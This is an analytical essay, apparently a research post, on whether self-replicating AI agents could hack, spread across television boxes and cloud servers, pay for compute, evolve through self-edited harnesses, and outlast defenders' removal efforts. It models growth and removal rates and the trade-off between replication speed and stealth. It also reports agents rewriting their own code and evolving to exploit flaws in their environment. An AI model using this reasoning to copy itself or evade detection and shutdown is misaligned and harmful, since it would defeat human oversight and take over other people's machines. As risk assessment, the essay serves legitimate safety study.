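An AI that has to bring its own weights to each new machine would spread slowly and conspicuously. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, said of Palisade's break-in experiments that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be like "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain", Futurism reports. The transfer would take more than 13 minutes at one gigabit per second, and about 11 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. By comparison, a conventional worm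 can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes, according to Tom's Hardware.

O'Reilly also thinks the test networks were too easy to attack, and that even moderate monitoring might make the results look much less frightening. The same objection applies to Zhou and Freeman's work on household devices, since they left the devices unprotected.

Hardware is another limit. Zhou and Freeman considered an AI population spread across as many devices as Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy of the Gemma model they had run on television boxes, a botnet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies. Together these would have roughly the computing power of 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, or five ordinary servers with eight GPUs each.

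This estimate makes one recent warning harder to believe. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that within a year AI might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). A population of AIs running on television boxes could be very widespread and still have too little computing power to be a strong opponent without data centres.

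Boudry bases his objection on the history of computer viruses and worms, which he calls a natural experiment in self-propagating software. They have had billions of machines to attack since the 1980s and have not come close to ending civilisation. He expects feral AI to face the same permanent arms race, in which neither side wins decisively. He was replying to a reader of one of his essays, who had pointed out that every processor has an owner who wants it for something else, so feral AI would always be fighting for computing power.

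The experiment is less relevant than Boudry suggests. He describes computer viruses as constantly mutating, but he and Friederich treated most of them in a joint paper as only marginally Darwinian because they copy themselves without mutating. People usually write the new versions. The history of malware therefore shows how well defenders cope with programs whose methods people choose in advance, and AI agents might not be limited to such methods.

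### How far the replies answer the sceptics

Transfer size is much less of an obstacle for smaller models. A model with 9 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, which the same home connection could send in half an hour. That is still a lot of data for a television box to send. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Zhou and Freeman expect multi-gigabyte downloads and unusual traffic between devices to reveal such a worm. A model split across several devices also has to keep exchanging data as it runs.

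O'Reilly's objection holds for companies, which he was talking about, but it is much weaker for household devices, whose owners rarely check what the devices send. These devices have poor hardware, however, so the objection about computing power applies more strongly to a population that retreats to them. Guan and colleagues' worm partly got around that problem by running the reasoning for the rest on a few GPU machines.

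Models that can adjust to unfamiliar machines weaken the argument from history. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* explains that Mirai, a 2016 botnet, could infect only the devices its creators had prepared for. Zhou and Freeman's small model adapted to most of the hardware they tried, but it already had access to the machines, so their result does not address O'Reilly's complaint about soft targets.

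Breaking into computers remains difficult for an AI worm, even on a network with deliberate weaknesses. In *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Clark breaks down one worm's 37 percent success rate by stage. The worm found weaknesses about 80 percent of the time, exploited those it found about 53 percent of the time, and copied itself after 88 percent of successful exploits. It had ready-made tools for the copying stage.

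A single company or government probably could not end an outbreak, because there would be no central point to switch off. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, believes the world is rapidly approaching a time when nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. But defenders can contain a population without switching it all off at once, by cleaning machines one by one, blocking its traffic and fixing the flaws it uses. Boudry predicts that defenders would contain feral AI but accepts that it would be very hard to eradicate, so the lack of a central point to switch off does not contradict his prediction.

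### Breaking in, paying and being copied by people

How much each obstacle matters depends on how the AI gets its machines. It could break into them, pay for them, or rely on people who want to run it.

An agent that breaks into computers doesn't pay for hardware, but it needs security flaws it can use. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, conclude that the main bottleneck for a highly damaging worm is an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software remotely, without any action by the user. They estimate that developing one costs between $100,000 and $10 million. Cheap household devices often have much weaker protection. Data centres would be more valuable targets. Zhou and Freeman mention a powerful model rapidly breaching them as one form replication might take, but their experiments did not test this.

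An agent that pays for computing power doesn't need to break into machines, but it has to make a profit. TechRadar describes Zhou and Freeman's suggestion that a worm could cover its costs by selling its services on a freelancing site. A worm running on television boxes would earn very little this way. One copy running on 15 boxes would produce 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, which would earn about three cents at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. All 133,000 copies would earn around $4,500 a day. Finished work might sell for more than raw text, but Claude Opus 4.7, a far more capable model, earned nothing in the trial that Wiblin describes.

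A more capable agent on rented machines would also spread slowly unless it was very profitable. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which earns $25 an hour and pays $20 an hour in rent, needs a week's rent in advance to start another copy. At a profit of $5 an hour, it would take 28 days to save the $3,360. If every copy did equally well, the population would double every 28 days. In practice, copies selling the same service would compete and push down the price.

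An AI that pays for cloud computing also depends on a few companies that can cut it off, which a worm might not. Cloud companies and payment services can close its accounts without finding every copy. Zhou and Freeman also raise the possibility of an agent stealing access to a commercial AI service, and the provider can block that access in the same way.

The security objections apply least when people do the copying. In *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, the mathematical biologist Wasburne points out that tools have always replicated through the people who find them useful. Obsidian blades, for example, led to spears, scalpels and kitchen knives. A commenter on *Personality self-replicators* suggests that most self-replicating agents may be ones that people are happy to have around and trade with. People might also copy an AI because they are attached to it. If a company withdrew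 an AI companion, a user might save its instructions and memories and restart it with an open-weight model.

When the owner of a machine asks for a copy of an AI agent, the large download raises no alarm and the owner supplies the hardware. Nobody removes the copy because it isn't seen as an infection. But if a person has to start each copy, this is still what Boudry calls domestication. It becomes self-replication only when owners let their agents make further copies without asking. The population of copies could then grow with the owners' consent, and those owners might resist attempts to remove it.

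People can also spread software without meaning to. ILOVEYOU, a 2000 email worm disguised as a love letter, infected about 50 million systems. Halstead and Righetti's list of major worms has no larger confirmed figure, and the worms that spread without users' help infected at most about 10 million systems each.

### The arithmetic of growth and removal

Zhou and Freeman think that a population on household devices might take days to double, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. As an illustration, suppose that it starts on 10 machines and doubles every 3 days. After t days, it occupies 10 × 2^(t/3) machines. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts Kimwolf at more than 1.8 million devices. The AI population would reach that size when 2^(t/3) = 180,000, which gives

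t = 3 × log₂ 180,000 ≈ 52 days.

The 3 days are an assumption, but they are consistent with Zhou and Freeman's measurements. Zhou and Freeman estimate that, at the speed of the television boxes, getting Qwen3.5-9B running on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours, and the larger Gemma model 71 to 150 hours. If each copy sets up one new copy at a time, the population cannot double faster than that setup time. Finding and entering new devices would add time, as would failed attempts.

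If the number of infected devices doubled every 28 hours, it would grow from 10 to two million in about three weeks. Tom's Hardware uses the same figures to argue that the threat is remote, calculating that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 agent-years. But that is the total amount of work, and the copies would be working at the same time. The stronger reason to think the threat is remote is that no small model has yet completed the whole process.

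Suppose the number of copies would double every 3 days if none were removed. Each copy then produces new ones at an average rate of ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.231 a day. The population shrinks if defenders remove copies at a higher rate than this, which means that copies must last less than 1 ÷ 0.231 days on average, or about 4.3 days.

| Average time before removal | Effect on the population | Time to grow from 10 machines to 1.8 million |
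|---|---|---|
| No removals | Doubles every 3 days | 52 days |
| 10 days | Doubles every 5.3 days | 92 days |
| 5 days | Doubles every 22 days | About 13 months |
| 4.3 days | Stays about the same | Never |
| 3 days | Halves every 6.8 days | Never |

These figures are also illustrative. Defenders do not have to find every copy quickly, and near the threshold a modest improvement in removal time matters a great deal. Cutting the average from 10 days to 5 delays the outbreak by almost ten months. The 4.3-day threshold would not apply if the 3-day doubling time already accounted for removals, because the population would then be growing despite the defenders' efforts.

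A single average can also mislead. A company with a security team might clean its machines within a day, while an infected television box might stay infected until its owner threw it away. The population would die out in the company but keep growing in people's homes. Defenders therefore have to beat the threshold on each kind of machine that can sustain the population by itself. They also have to fix the flaw that let the AI in, or it can return.

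Growth would slow as vulnerable machines ran out. Once the AI occupied half of them, about half of its attempts at random targets would reach machines it already had. Copying faster would also create more traffic, which would make the copies easier to notice and could get them shut down sooner. Zhou and Freeman think this trade-off between speed and stealth favours defenders.

### What has stopped past outbreaks

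WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, infected about 230,000 systems in 2017. Halstead and Righetti report that an accidental kill switch halted it after seven hours. Each copy checked whether a certain web address was active and stopped if it was, and a security researcher registered the address. This worked against every copy because they all ran the same code.

This was partly luck. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and that NotPetya, a worm released later that year, caused about $10 billion. They think worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion. Worms' record of never causing a global catastrophe is therefore somewhat less reassuring than it sounds, though even $100 billion in damage would be far from the end of civilisation.

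A slow AI worm would give defenders more time than WannaCry did. If it needed at least 28 hours to set up each copy, defenders who responded within seven hours would act before it had made its first copy. But someone would have to notice it that early, and one infected television box attracts much less attention than thousands of locked computers.

Prevention has probably done more than emergency responses to stop worms. Of the 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti list, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004 and only four since. During the early outbreaks, Microsoft introduced email filtering and regular security updates. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 percent. Halstead and Righetti consider the data on the decline weak, but they find independent evidence that launching a worm became harder. In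 the arithmetic above, these measures slow growth, so defenders have fewer infected machines to clean.

They have worked much less well on devices that nobody maintains. Centrum.cz reports that millions of cheap Android boxes relay other people's internet traffic without their owners' knowledge, and that some leave the factory poorly protected. Kimwolf exploited devices like these. A botnet can last a long time if its victims barely notice it, and a slow AI population might last for the same reason.

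Operators' restraint has also limited the damage. Conficker infected about 10 million systems from 2008 onwards, but its operators never used it for a major attack because they feared prosecution. The threat of prison can't deter a population of AI agents with no operator, although it might deter someone from releasing such a population.

AI could also remove the bottleneck that has kept most hackers from building major worms. In a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the result is imprecise.

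The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative because Anthropic's Claude Mythos is much better than earlier models at developing exploits. They find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability, without safeguards, would already meet the condition. The same skills would help defenders find and fix flaws first, and Halstead and Righetti do not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. An AI worm also needn't be as damaging as the attacks in the survey, which involved destroying data, and it could do better by leaving its hosts working.

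### Small enough to spread and capable enough to adapt

A self-replicating AI has to be small enough to run on the machines it captures and capable enough to capture more. These requirements currently conflict. GLM-5.2 completed the full sequence in Zhou and Freeman's simplified test, but it is far too large to run on a television box.

A larger model can be split across many devices to fit in memory, but this takes longer. By Zhou and Freeman's estimates, Gemma would take about two and a half to three times as long as Qwen3.5-9B to set up a copy, so it would have to succeed at least two and a half times as often to spread as fast. It might do so on unfamiliar or better-protected devices, where the smaller model would often fail. On many identical, unprotected devices, the smaller model would probably spread faster, and a conventional worm with no model would spread faster than either.

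Large models could guide small ones, as GLM-5.2 did in the test. But Tom's Hardware notes that the smaller models could not make meaningful use of a larger model's help when they had to ask for it. A few large models directing thousands of small ones would also be a natural target for defenders. Tom's Hardware suggests another compromise, in which ordinary code does the routine work and an AI model handles the unexpected. Slow hardware would matter less because the model would run only occasionally. Such a worm might be more practical than one that reasons through every step, but it would still need access to a capable model when its code failed. The agents described in *Personality self-replicators* copy only a few text files, which avoids the conflict over size, but they depend on a hosted model.

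The conflict will ease as small models improve and household devices get better hardware. Some new security cameras and video-conferencing systems already include chips designed to run small AI models. If a model that fits on such devices can do everything GLM-5.2 did and also break into computers, the main technical barrier to a population without central points will be gone. By then, defenders will also have better models, and data centres to run them in. A small model would struggle to beat those models on a well-defended network, but it might not need to if enough household devices remained undefended.

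## Whether the copies would change and pass the changes on

A model that spread to millions of household devices would not be evolving if every copy were the same. Organisms can't avoid copying errors, but an AI system could go through thousands of generations without one, because a program can check that two files match by comparing their checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost always changes if even one character does.

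Heritable variation would therefore have to come mainly from agents or people editing the files between copies. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) divides a harness into memory, skills (tools and routines that the model can call) and protocols (rules such as the system prompt). Agents can edit all three. Changing the model itself requires adding an adapter, merging it with another model or retraining it.

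| Change | How it arises | When replicas inherit it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited instructions | An agent rewrites its prompt, or loses part of it in a summary. | The agent copies its current prompt, not the original. | Seconds or minutes of running the model |
| Stored memories | An agent notes what it did and learned. | The copy includes the notes. | Almost nothing, though long notes slow the model down |
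| New tools | An agent writes a program or downloads one. | The copy includes the program, and it works on the new machine. | Some writing and testing |
| Adapters | Training produces a small set of extra weights. | The copy includes the adapter and the model it fits. | Training examples, and hardware that can train with the whole model loaded |
| Merged models | A program combines the weights of related models. | The copy includes the merged weights. | No training, but room for the files of every model involved |
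| Retrained weights | Further training changes the model itself. | The copy includes the new weights. | Training examples, and several times the memory needed to run the model |

### Why the harness is cheaper to change

A prompt of 10,000 words takes up about 60 kilobytes, while the weights of a 14-billion-weight model take up 28 gigabytes, nearly half a million times as much. The prompt is also easier for an agent to change. The agent can read its instructions, work out that one of them caused a failure, and replace it. It can't do this with its weights, because no single weight corresponds to an instruction, so it has to find useful changes by training.

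Common training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight because they store several extra numbers for each one. Retraining the 26-billion-weight model that Zhou and Freeman ran on 15 television boxes would therefore take about 416 gigabytes of memory, but the boxes had 60 gigabytes in total. They could still rewrite a 500-token instruction in about 21 minutes.

Training can also destroy abilities that a model already has. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, among the unsolved problems. An agent that retrained itself to write better code might become worse at installing copies of itself. A population on cheap hardware would therefore vary mostly in its harness, at least until it reached better machines or people supplied it with new models.

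### Acquired and designed changes

Biologists call the inheritance of acquired characteristics Lamarckian. It occurs only to a limited extent in organisms. Some bacteria, for example, store fragments of a virus's DNA in their own genome after an infection, and their descendants inherit the protection. An AI agent passes on its acquired characteristics whenever it copies its current files. One replica could learn how to install a model on an unfamiliar device, and all its descendants would start with the solution.

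An agent can also design the changes to itself. AutoML-Zero made random changes to short programs, but Promptbreeder had a language model rewrite prompts, and it also evolved the instructions for rewriting them. "Darwin Gödel Machine" (2025) reported that changes written by a language model raised the system's score on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, from 20 to 50 percent.

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that played Pokémon games and could change almost everything about themselves except the model. Every so often, the model reviewed its recent play for failures and edited its own prompt, memory, skills and sub-agents (specialised helpers), without restarting the game. With this method, Google's Gemini Pro reached all 31 milestones in Pokémon Emerald at a median cost of $130, compared with 98 percent of them for $215 when it used a minimal harness that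 it could not edit.

Agents could also benefit from what earlier agents had learned. In Pokémon Red, agents that started with a harness refined in a previous run and kept refining it reached every milestone with fewer button presses than agents that started from scratch. In a follow-up post with the same main title, *Continual Harness*, Karten reports that saved skills supplied 62 percent of the agent's actions across 25 other games.

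The method did not help every model. Gemini Flash-Lite, the weakest of the three Gemini models tested, reached 20 percent of the Emerald milestones with the minimal harness but only 3 to 13 percent when it could edit its own harness. The comparisons rest on a few runs each, but they suggest that an agent needs some minimum ability before its own changes do more good than harm. This matters for replicators on household devices because only small models fit on them.

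A capable agent can also change for the worse. In an earlier Pokémon run, Karten and colleagues watched an agent delete an existing tool, write a replacement, and store an instruction in its memory to trust the new tool's output. It then called the tool in the wrong format and was stuck for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours. If it had copied itself during that time, the copies would have inherited both the tool and the instruction to trust it.

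Karten and colleagues also updated the weights of an open-weight model, Gemma 4, as it played. A stronger model corrected its weakest stretches of play, and training on the corrections helped it get further in the game. None of the open-weight models they tested, which had up to 31 billion weights, was good enough to correct its own play. To improve its weights this way, a rogue lineage would need access to a better model and the hardware for training.

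Rana and Singh cite *Continual Harness* as a sign that regulators urgently need to assess whether AI systems can evolve. The paper is good evidence that agents can make useful changes and that later agents can inherit them. But each run had a single agent, and the researchers decided which harness to pass on, so there was no population in which some harnesses spread at the expense of others.

### Borrowing from other lineages

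Müller and colleagues compare AI that borrows code to bacteria, which often exchange genes on plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass from cell to cell. A resistance gene that evolved once can spread this way to other species. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues also compare borrowing code to cancer's use of developmental programs already in the patient's genome.

The comparison with bacteria fits the harness better than the weights. Almost any agent can use a text instruction or a standard program, whatever model it runs on. Merging weights generally works only for models with the same internal layout, and works best when they descend from the same original model, so it is more like breeding within a species. An agent could get around this restriction by replacing its whole model with a better one that someone had released, while keeping its own notes and tools.

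Borrowing would spread useful changes faster, but it could also weaken selection. If a replica finds a faster way to copy itself and immediately shares it with all the others, they all improve together and no variant gains an advantage, so the population adapts without selection. Selection would have more variation to act on if replicas shared only with their own descendants, or if some couldn't use what others sent them.

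### Neural networks that copy themselves

In most simulations of evolution, the researcher's software copies the individuals and adds the mutations. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, had neural networks do the copying. Each network had a 100-bit genotype, which encoded a short program describing its layout and training settings. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy strings of bits, and then copied its own genotype. Its copying errors were the mutations, and its accuracy on the digits determined how many offspring it could expect.

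The main experiment ran 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. At about 17.5 minutes per generation on an eight-GPU machine, this would take roughly 73 days. Twenty-four mutations spread through the whole population, and 16 of them changed the program. The mutation rate also evolved, falling 175-fold to about 0.04 errors per copy, partly because some mutations made networks devote more of their training to copying. One mutation did the reverse, raising accuracy on the digits from 93 to 96 percent but increasing copying errors from fewer than 0.02 to 5.5 per copy.

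Each network started with random weights and had to learn both tasks again rather than inheriting learned weights, so this was closer to biological than to Lamarckian inheritance. Shvartzman and Ram also had to train a separate network to translate genotypes into programs so that small mutations usually had little effect. Otherwise, most mutants would not have run. An AI agent's tools have no such protection, so a random change to their code would often break them. Random changes to its written instructions would do less harm, since a language model can usually follow a sentence with a word missing.

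*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the systems in the AI risk debate. A large language model wrote the first genome, which was used to build and train a small language model. That model then wrote out the genome again, and the process continued for several generations, with mutations passed on. The paper concludes that a language model can be a Darwinian replicator. However, the only ordinary large language model in the tests, one of the smallest available, could not pass on its full competence within the computing budget. The models also did not have to find or enter new machines.

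### The error threshold

Evolution needs some variation, but too much destroys what a lineage has already gained. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, now called the error threshold, in the 1970s. Suppose an agent summarises 18 instructions for each copy it makes, and each instruction has a 98 percent chance of surviving. The chance that all 18 survive is 0.98^18, or about 70 percent. The other 30 percent of copies lose at least one instruction. They can still replicate, but more slowly, and their descendants never recover what was lost.

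Let a be the number of copies that an intact agent makes in a given time, and b the number that a damaged one makes. Only 70 percent of the intact agent's copies are intact, so it adds 0.7a intact agents, while each damaged agent adds b damaged ones. If machines are limited and defenders remove both kinds at the same rate, the intact variant persists only if

0.7 × a > b, or a ÷ b > 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43.

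Intact agents therefore persist only if they reproduce at least 1.43 times as fast as damaged ones. If they reproduce 1.5 times as fast, they settle at about 10 percent of the population, and at twice as fast, about 40 percent. Below the 1.43 threshold, their share falls towards zero.

The threshold rises quickly with the amount of information that can be miscopied. With 100 instructions instead of 18, only about 13 percent of copies would be intact, and the intact variant would have to reproduce about 7.5 times as fast. At the low mutation rate that Shvartzman and Ram's networks eventually reached, about 96 percent of copies would be exact, and the intact variant would have to reproduce only about 4 percent faster.

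A population below the threshold doesn't necessarily die out. The damaged agents still replicate and may still do harm, but the lineage can't build one improvement on another. Damage that stops a copy from working altogether wastes the effort of making it, but matters less for inheritance because the copy leaves no descendants to carry the error.

Unlike organisms, AI agents can avoid the threshold by copying their files exactly and changing them only when they have a reason to. They can therefore make useful changes often without making many copying errors. But an agent that condenses its memory to save space may lose information each time, and small models are likely to make more mistakes when they do this. In the Pokémon experiments, the weakest model's edits were harmful even without self-replication.

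### Keeping the copies identical

An agent could prevent drift altogether by deleting any replica whose files differed from the original, and the checks would take very little compute. If every replica did this reliably, the population could spread without evolving.

Some harnesses already restrict change, though their designers wanted reliability rather than protection against rogue replication. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), the model stays fixed, and a proposed change to the harness takes effect only after a test shows that it is valid, improves current performance and preserves behaviour that worked before. *Prime Agent* (2026) has a base prompt that the agent can't change, and it records all other edits so that the agent or its operator can undo them. New notes last for one session unless someone explicitly asks to keep them longer. A replica of such an agent would inherit far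 fewer accidental changes.

Lineages might stop varying even if no one restricts them. Some populations in *Self-Replicating Language Models* set their own mutation rate to zero, then copied themselves perfectly and no longer evolved. The paper suggests that Darwinian evolution in such replicators may limit itself.

Replicas might well prevent changes by checking their copies, but this safeguard may not last, because each replica has to inherit the instruction to check. Suppose one copy in 10,000 loses the instruction but can still replicate. By the time the population had made 100,000 copies, it would probably have produced about ten unchecked lineages, and nothing in those lineages would stop further changes. The checked replicas could eliminate those lineages only if they could find them and had access to their machines.

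Strict checking also conflicts with learning. If every replica has to match the original exactly, none can inherit the solution to a problem the original never met. When defenders fix the flaw the population exploits, either each replica has to find a new way in by itself or the population has to allow some change. An agent could keep its goals and checking instructions fixed and allow only its notes to change. That would preserve most of the benefit of learning, but variation in the notes alone could still affect which replicas spread.

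### Inheritance in the replication experiments

In the experiments where agents copied themselves, the copies differed very little from their parents. In the three-hop run described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each replica received the same weights, harness and prompt as its parent. In every round of the separate tests on simulated machines, agents found the target application in 96 to 100 percent of the runs they did not refuse. Fewer runs produced a working copy in later rounds, but this doesn't show that replicas deteriorated, because each round used a different security flaw.

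Some of Palisade's agents downloaded a public model instead of copying the model files from the original machine. If an agent had retrained its weights, a replica made this way would not inherit those changes. It could still inherit the agent's notes and tools, because those would have to come from the parent.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built reached up to seven generations, all running the same unaltered model. New replicas received their parent's knowledge of which machines remained, and agents shared useful discoveries with the whole population. The researchers had designed both this inheritance and this exchange of acquired information into the harness.

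Guan and colleagues had not told the worm to improve itself, yet on several occasions it rewrote its own code after failing to break in or replicate. This is the closest any of these experiments came to unplanned heritable variation, since replicas copy their code to the next machine. However, the researchers set out to measure how well the worm found weaknesses, exploited them and copied itself, not whether rewritten code helped later generations. Seven generations on 33 machines would also be too few to distinguish selection from luck.

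No published experiment appears to have let self-replicating language-model agents diverge freely over many generations. Researchers could start with identical agents on an isolated network, let them edit and copy their own harnesses, and let competition for machines determine which ones survive. In a second population, the researchers would restore the original files after every copy. After a few hundred generations, they could put early and late agents from each population on fresh machines and compare how fast they replicated. If only the late agents from the first population had become faster, and their descendants stayed faster, the agents would have passed on an improvement that no person had selected.

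## What selection would favour, and how much harm would follow

Nobody has yet let self-replicating language-model agents evolve freely, but researchers have run such experiments with short programs, strands of RNA and small neural networks. Their results are the best available guide to what selection might favour in AI when only survival and copying count. Some of the replicators evolved to exploit others or their surroundings. Some also lost abilities, which is some evidence against the view that evolving AI would keep getting more capable.

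### Exploitation without intent

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, began each run of the Tierra system with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Once programs filled about 80 percent of the memory, the system started deleting them, generally starting with the oldest and most error-prone. A program could read and run its neighbours' instructions but not overwrite them. The first parasites came from a small mutation.

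Each program searched for markers at its own start and end, then copied everything between them. Flipping a single bit could turn a marker in the middle into an end marker. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the code that did the copying. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but they could search for the missing code, find it in a nearby program and run it there.

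These parasites had less to copy, so they outcompeted their hosts under conditions that favoured small programs. They did not damage their hosts directly. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find copying code within reach and died, and the hosts recovered. In other runs, hyperparasites evolved. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's code, the code reset the parasite's processor, which then copied the hyperparasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. The next programs to evolve had 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Cheats with 27 instructions then evolved and exploited this cooperation.

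AI agents could exploit one another in a similar way. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, replicas on weak machines sent their queries to a model on a stronger one. A variant that sent its queries to a rival lineage's model would not need to capture a strong machine. However, Ray made exploitation easy by letting every program run its neighbours' code, whereas rival AI lineages might protect their models with passwords.

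Selection can also favour behaviour that exploits flaws in an environment. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) put small neural networks into video games and gave them no reward for playing well. A network that stayed alive had more chances to leave a mutated copy. In Pong, the networks found a paddle position from which the opponent returned the ball to the same spot forever. In Space Invaders, where killing the last alien ended the game, they killed all but one.

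Schmidgall and Hays then required some networks to also obtain energy. A simulated cheetah that gained energy by moving forward learned to run. A robot arm that gained energy by touching targets spun in circles to sweep over every possible position, until the researchers made movement use energy. The networks were tiny and the software copied them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how capable AI agents would evolve. But it suggests that a lineage would do useful work only if its survival depended on that work. For example, an agent would have to keep earning money to rent a server, but not to run on a stolen one.

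### Abilities that do not pay

Replicators can also lose abilities. *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967) describes an experiment in which the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria reproduced in a test tube containing the enzyme that copies it and the necessary raw materials. After 20 minutes, the researchers moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They repeated this more than 70 times, eventually allowing only five minutes between transfers, so the RNA that copied fastest came to dominate.

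After the fourth transfer, the tubes produced no more infectious RNA. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 percent of its length and was producing new molecules 15 times as fast. Its shorter length accounts for about a sixfold increase, and the enzyme also assembled the RNA more efficiently. The original virus needed genes for its coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the tube, the RNA had no cells to infect and the researchers supplied the enzyme, so those genes only slowed copying.

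An AI agent that calls a hosted model likewise does not need to carry its own weights. As long as the host keeps serving it, selection would favour variants that carry less, even though this leaves the lineage dependent on the host.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in language-model agents. For 25 rounds, the researchers gave hard arithmetic problems to 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. The researchers replaced agents that went bankrupt with new ones, whose instructions were altered copies of the most profitable survivors' instructions.

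In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In another, wrong answers were free, but each output token cost one unit. At the initial average of 309 tokens, an agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell to 10 percent because the agents no longer worked through the problems. The agents could not have been scheming, because nobody had told them the rules or given them any feedback.

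As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, though the change was not statistically significant. Selection therefore caused the collapse in the second market, rather than the process of rewriting instructions. But the agents evolved under human rules, because the researchers set the prices and did the copying.

Selection can favour longer programs or shorter ones, depending on how processing time is shared out. Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, reports that Tierra's smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. But when Ray gave longer programs proportionally more processing time, populations stayed near 80 instructions for long periods and then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800. In one run that favoured large programs, some grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

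A rogue AI lineage would probably keep the abilities that helped it acquire and hold machines. It would have no use for most of what a language model knows. It could not easily cut this knowledge out of its weights, but it could switch to a smaller model that could still spread. Better defences, however, would favour more capable variants, because only those could reproduce once the easy targets were gone. Whether evolving AI became more capable would therefore depend on whether its environment continued to favour capability.

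### How severe a parasite becomes

A parasite that multiplies faster inside its host may do more damage but also infect more new hosts. If it kills the host too quickly, however, it loses the means to spread. Biologists once concluded from this limit that parasites always become milder with time. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* explains that they could not confirm such a trend and came to think that harming its host can benefit a parasite.

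Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, express this trade-off with a standard formula for the number of new infections that each infected host causes:

R₀ = β × S ÷ (μ + ν + γ).

Here β is the rate at which the parasite spreads to susceptible hosts and S is the number of those hosts. The other three terms are the rates at which infected hosts die of other causes (μ), die of the infection (ν) and recover (γ). The trade-off arises because faster multiplication raises both β and ν. If a parasite could raise β without raising ν, it would simply become more infectious.

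Much depends on how transmission (β) rises with harm (ν). According to *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*, selection favours moderate harm if extra harm brings diminishing gains in transmission, but as much harm as possible if the gains keep growing. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* reports that the first evidence for a trade-off between harm and transmission came from the myxoma virus in rabbits.

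The same reasoning works for software. Suppose three variants of an AI agent take different shares of each captured machine's processing power. The greedier ones copy themselves faster, but the owner notices them sooner. These figures are invented for illustration:

| Share of processing power taken | New copies a day | Average days before removal | New copies before removal | Initial net growth a day |
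|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 25% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 37.5% |

While uninfected machines are plentiful, the greediest variant grows fastest. Once they become scarce, the middle variant wins, because it makes the most copies before it is removed and so can persist with fewer free machines. Cressler and colleagues describe an experiment in which a virus that infects bacteria followed this pattern, where a severe strain dominated early in the epidemic and a milder one dominated later.

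Routine cleaning could reverse the result. If defenders removed a further tenth of all copies each day, regardless of how they behaved, the three variants would leave 0.8, 2.0 and 2.2 new copies. The greediest variant would then have a slight advantage even in the long run, because careful variants would no longer survive long enough to benefit from their caution. Defenders would still be better off, because there would be far fewer copies.

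In theory, selection also favours more harmful parasites when hosts mix widely and when unrelated strains compete within one host, according to Cressler and colleagues. It favours milder ones when parasites pass from parents to offspring or share a host with close relatives. The internet lets software reach almost any connected machine, which favours greater harm. An agent that spreads only when its owner copies it to a new computer is more like a parasite passed from parent to offspring, and does best if the owner is happy with it. Direct evidence for the trade-off is scarce, but experiments support the predictions about mixing and transmission from parent to offspring.

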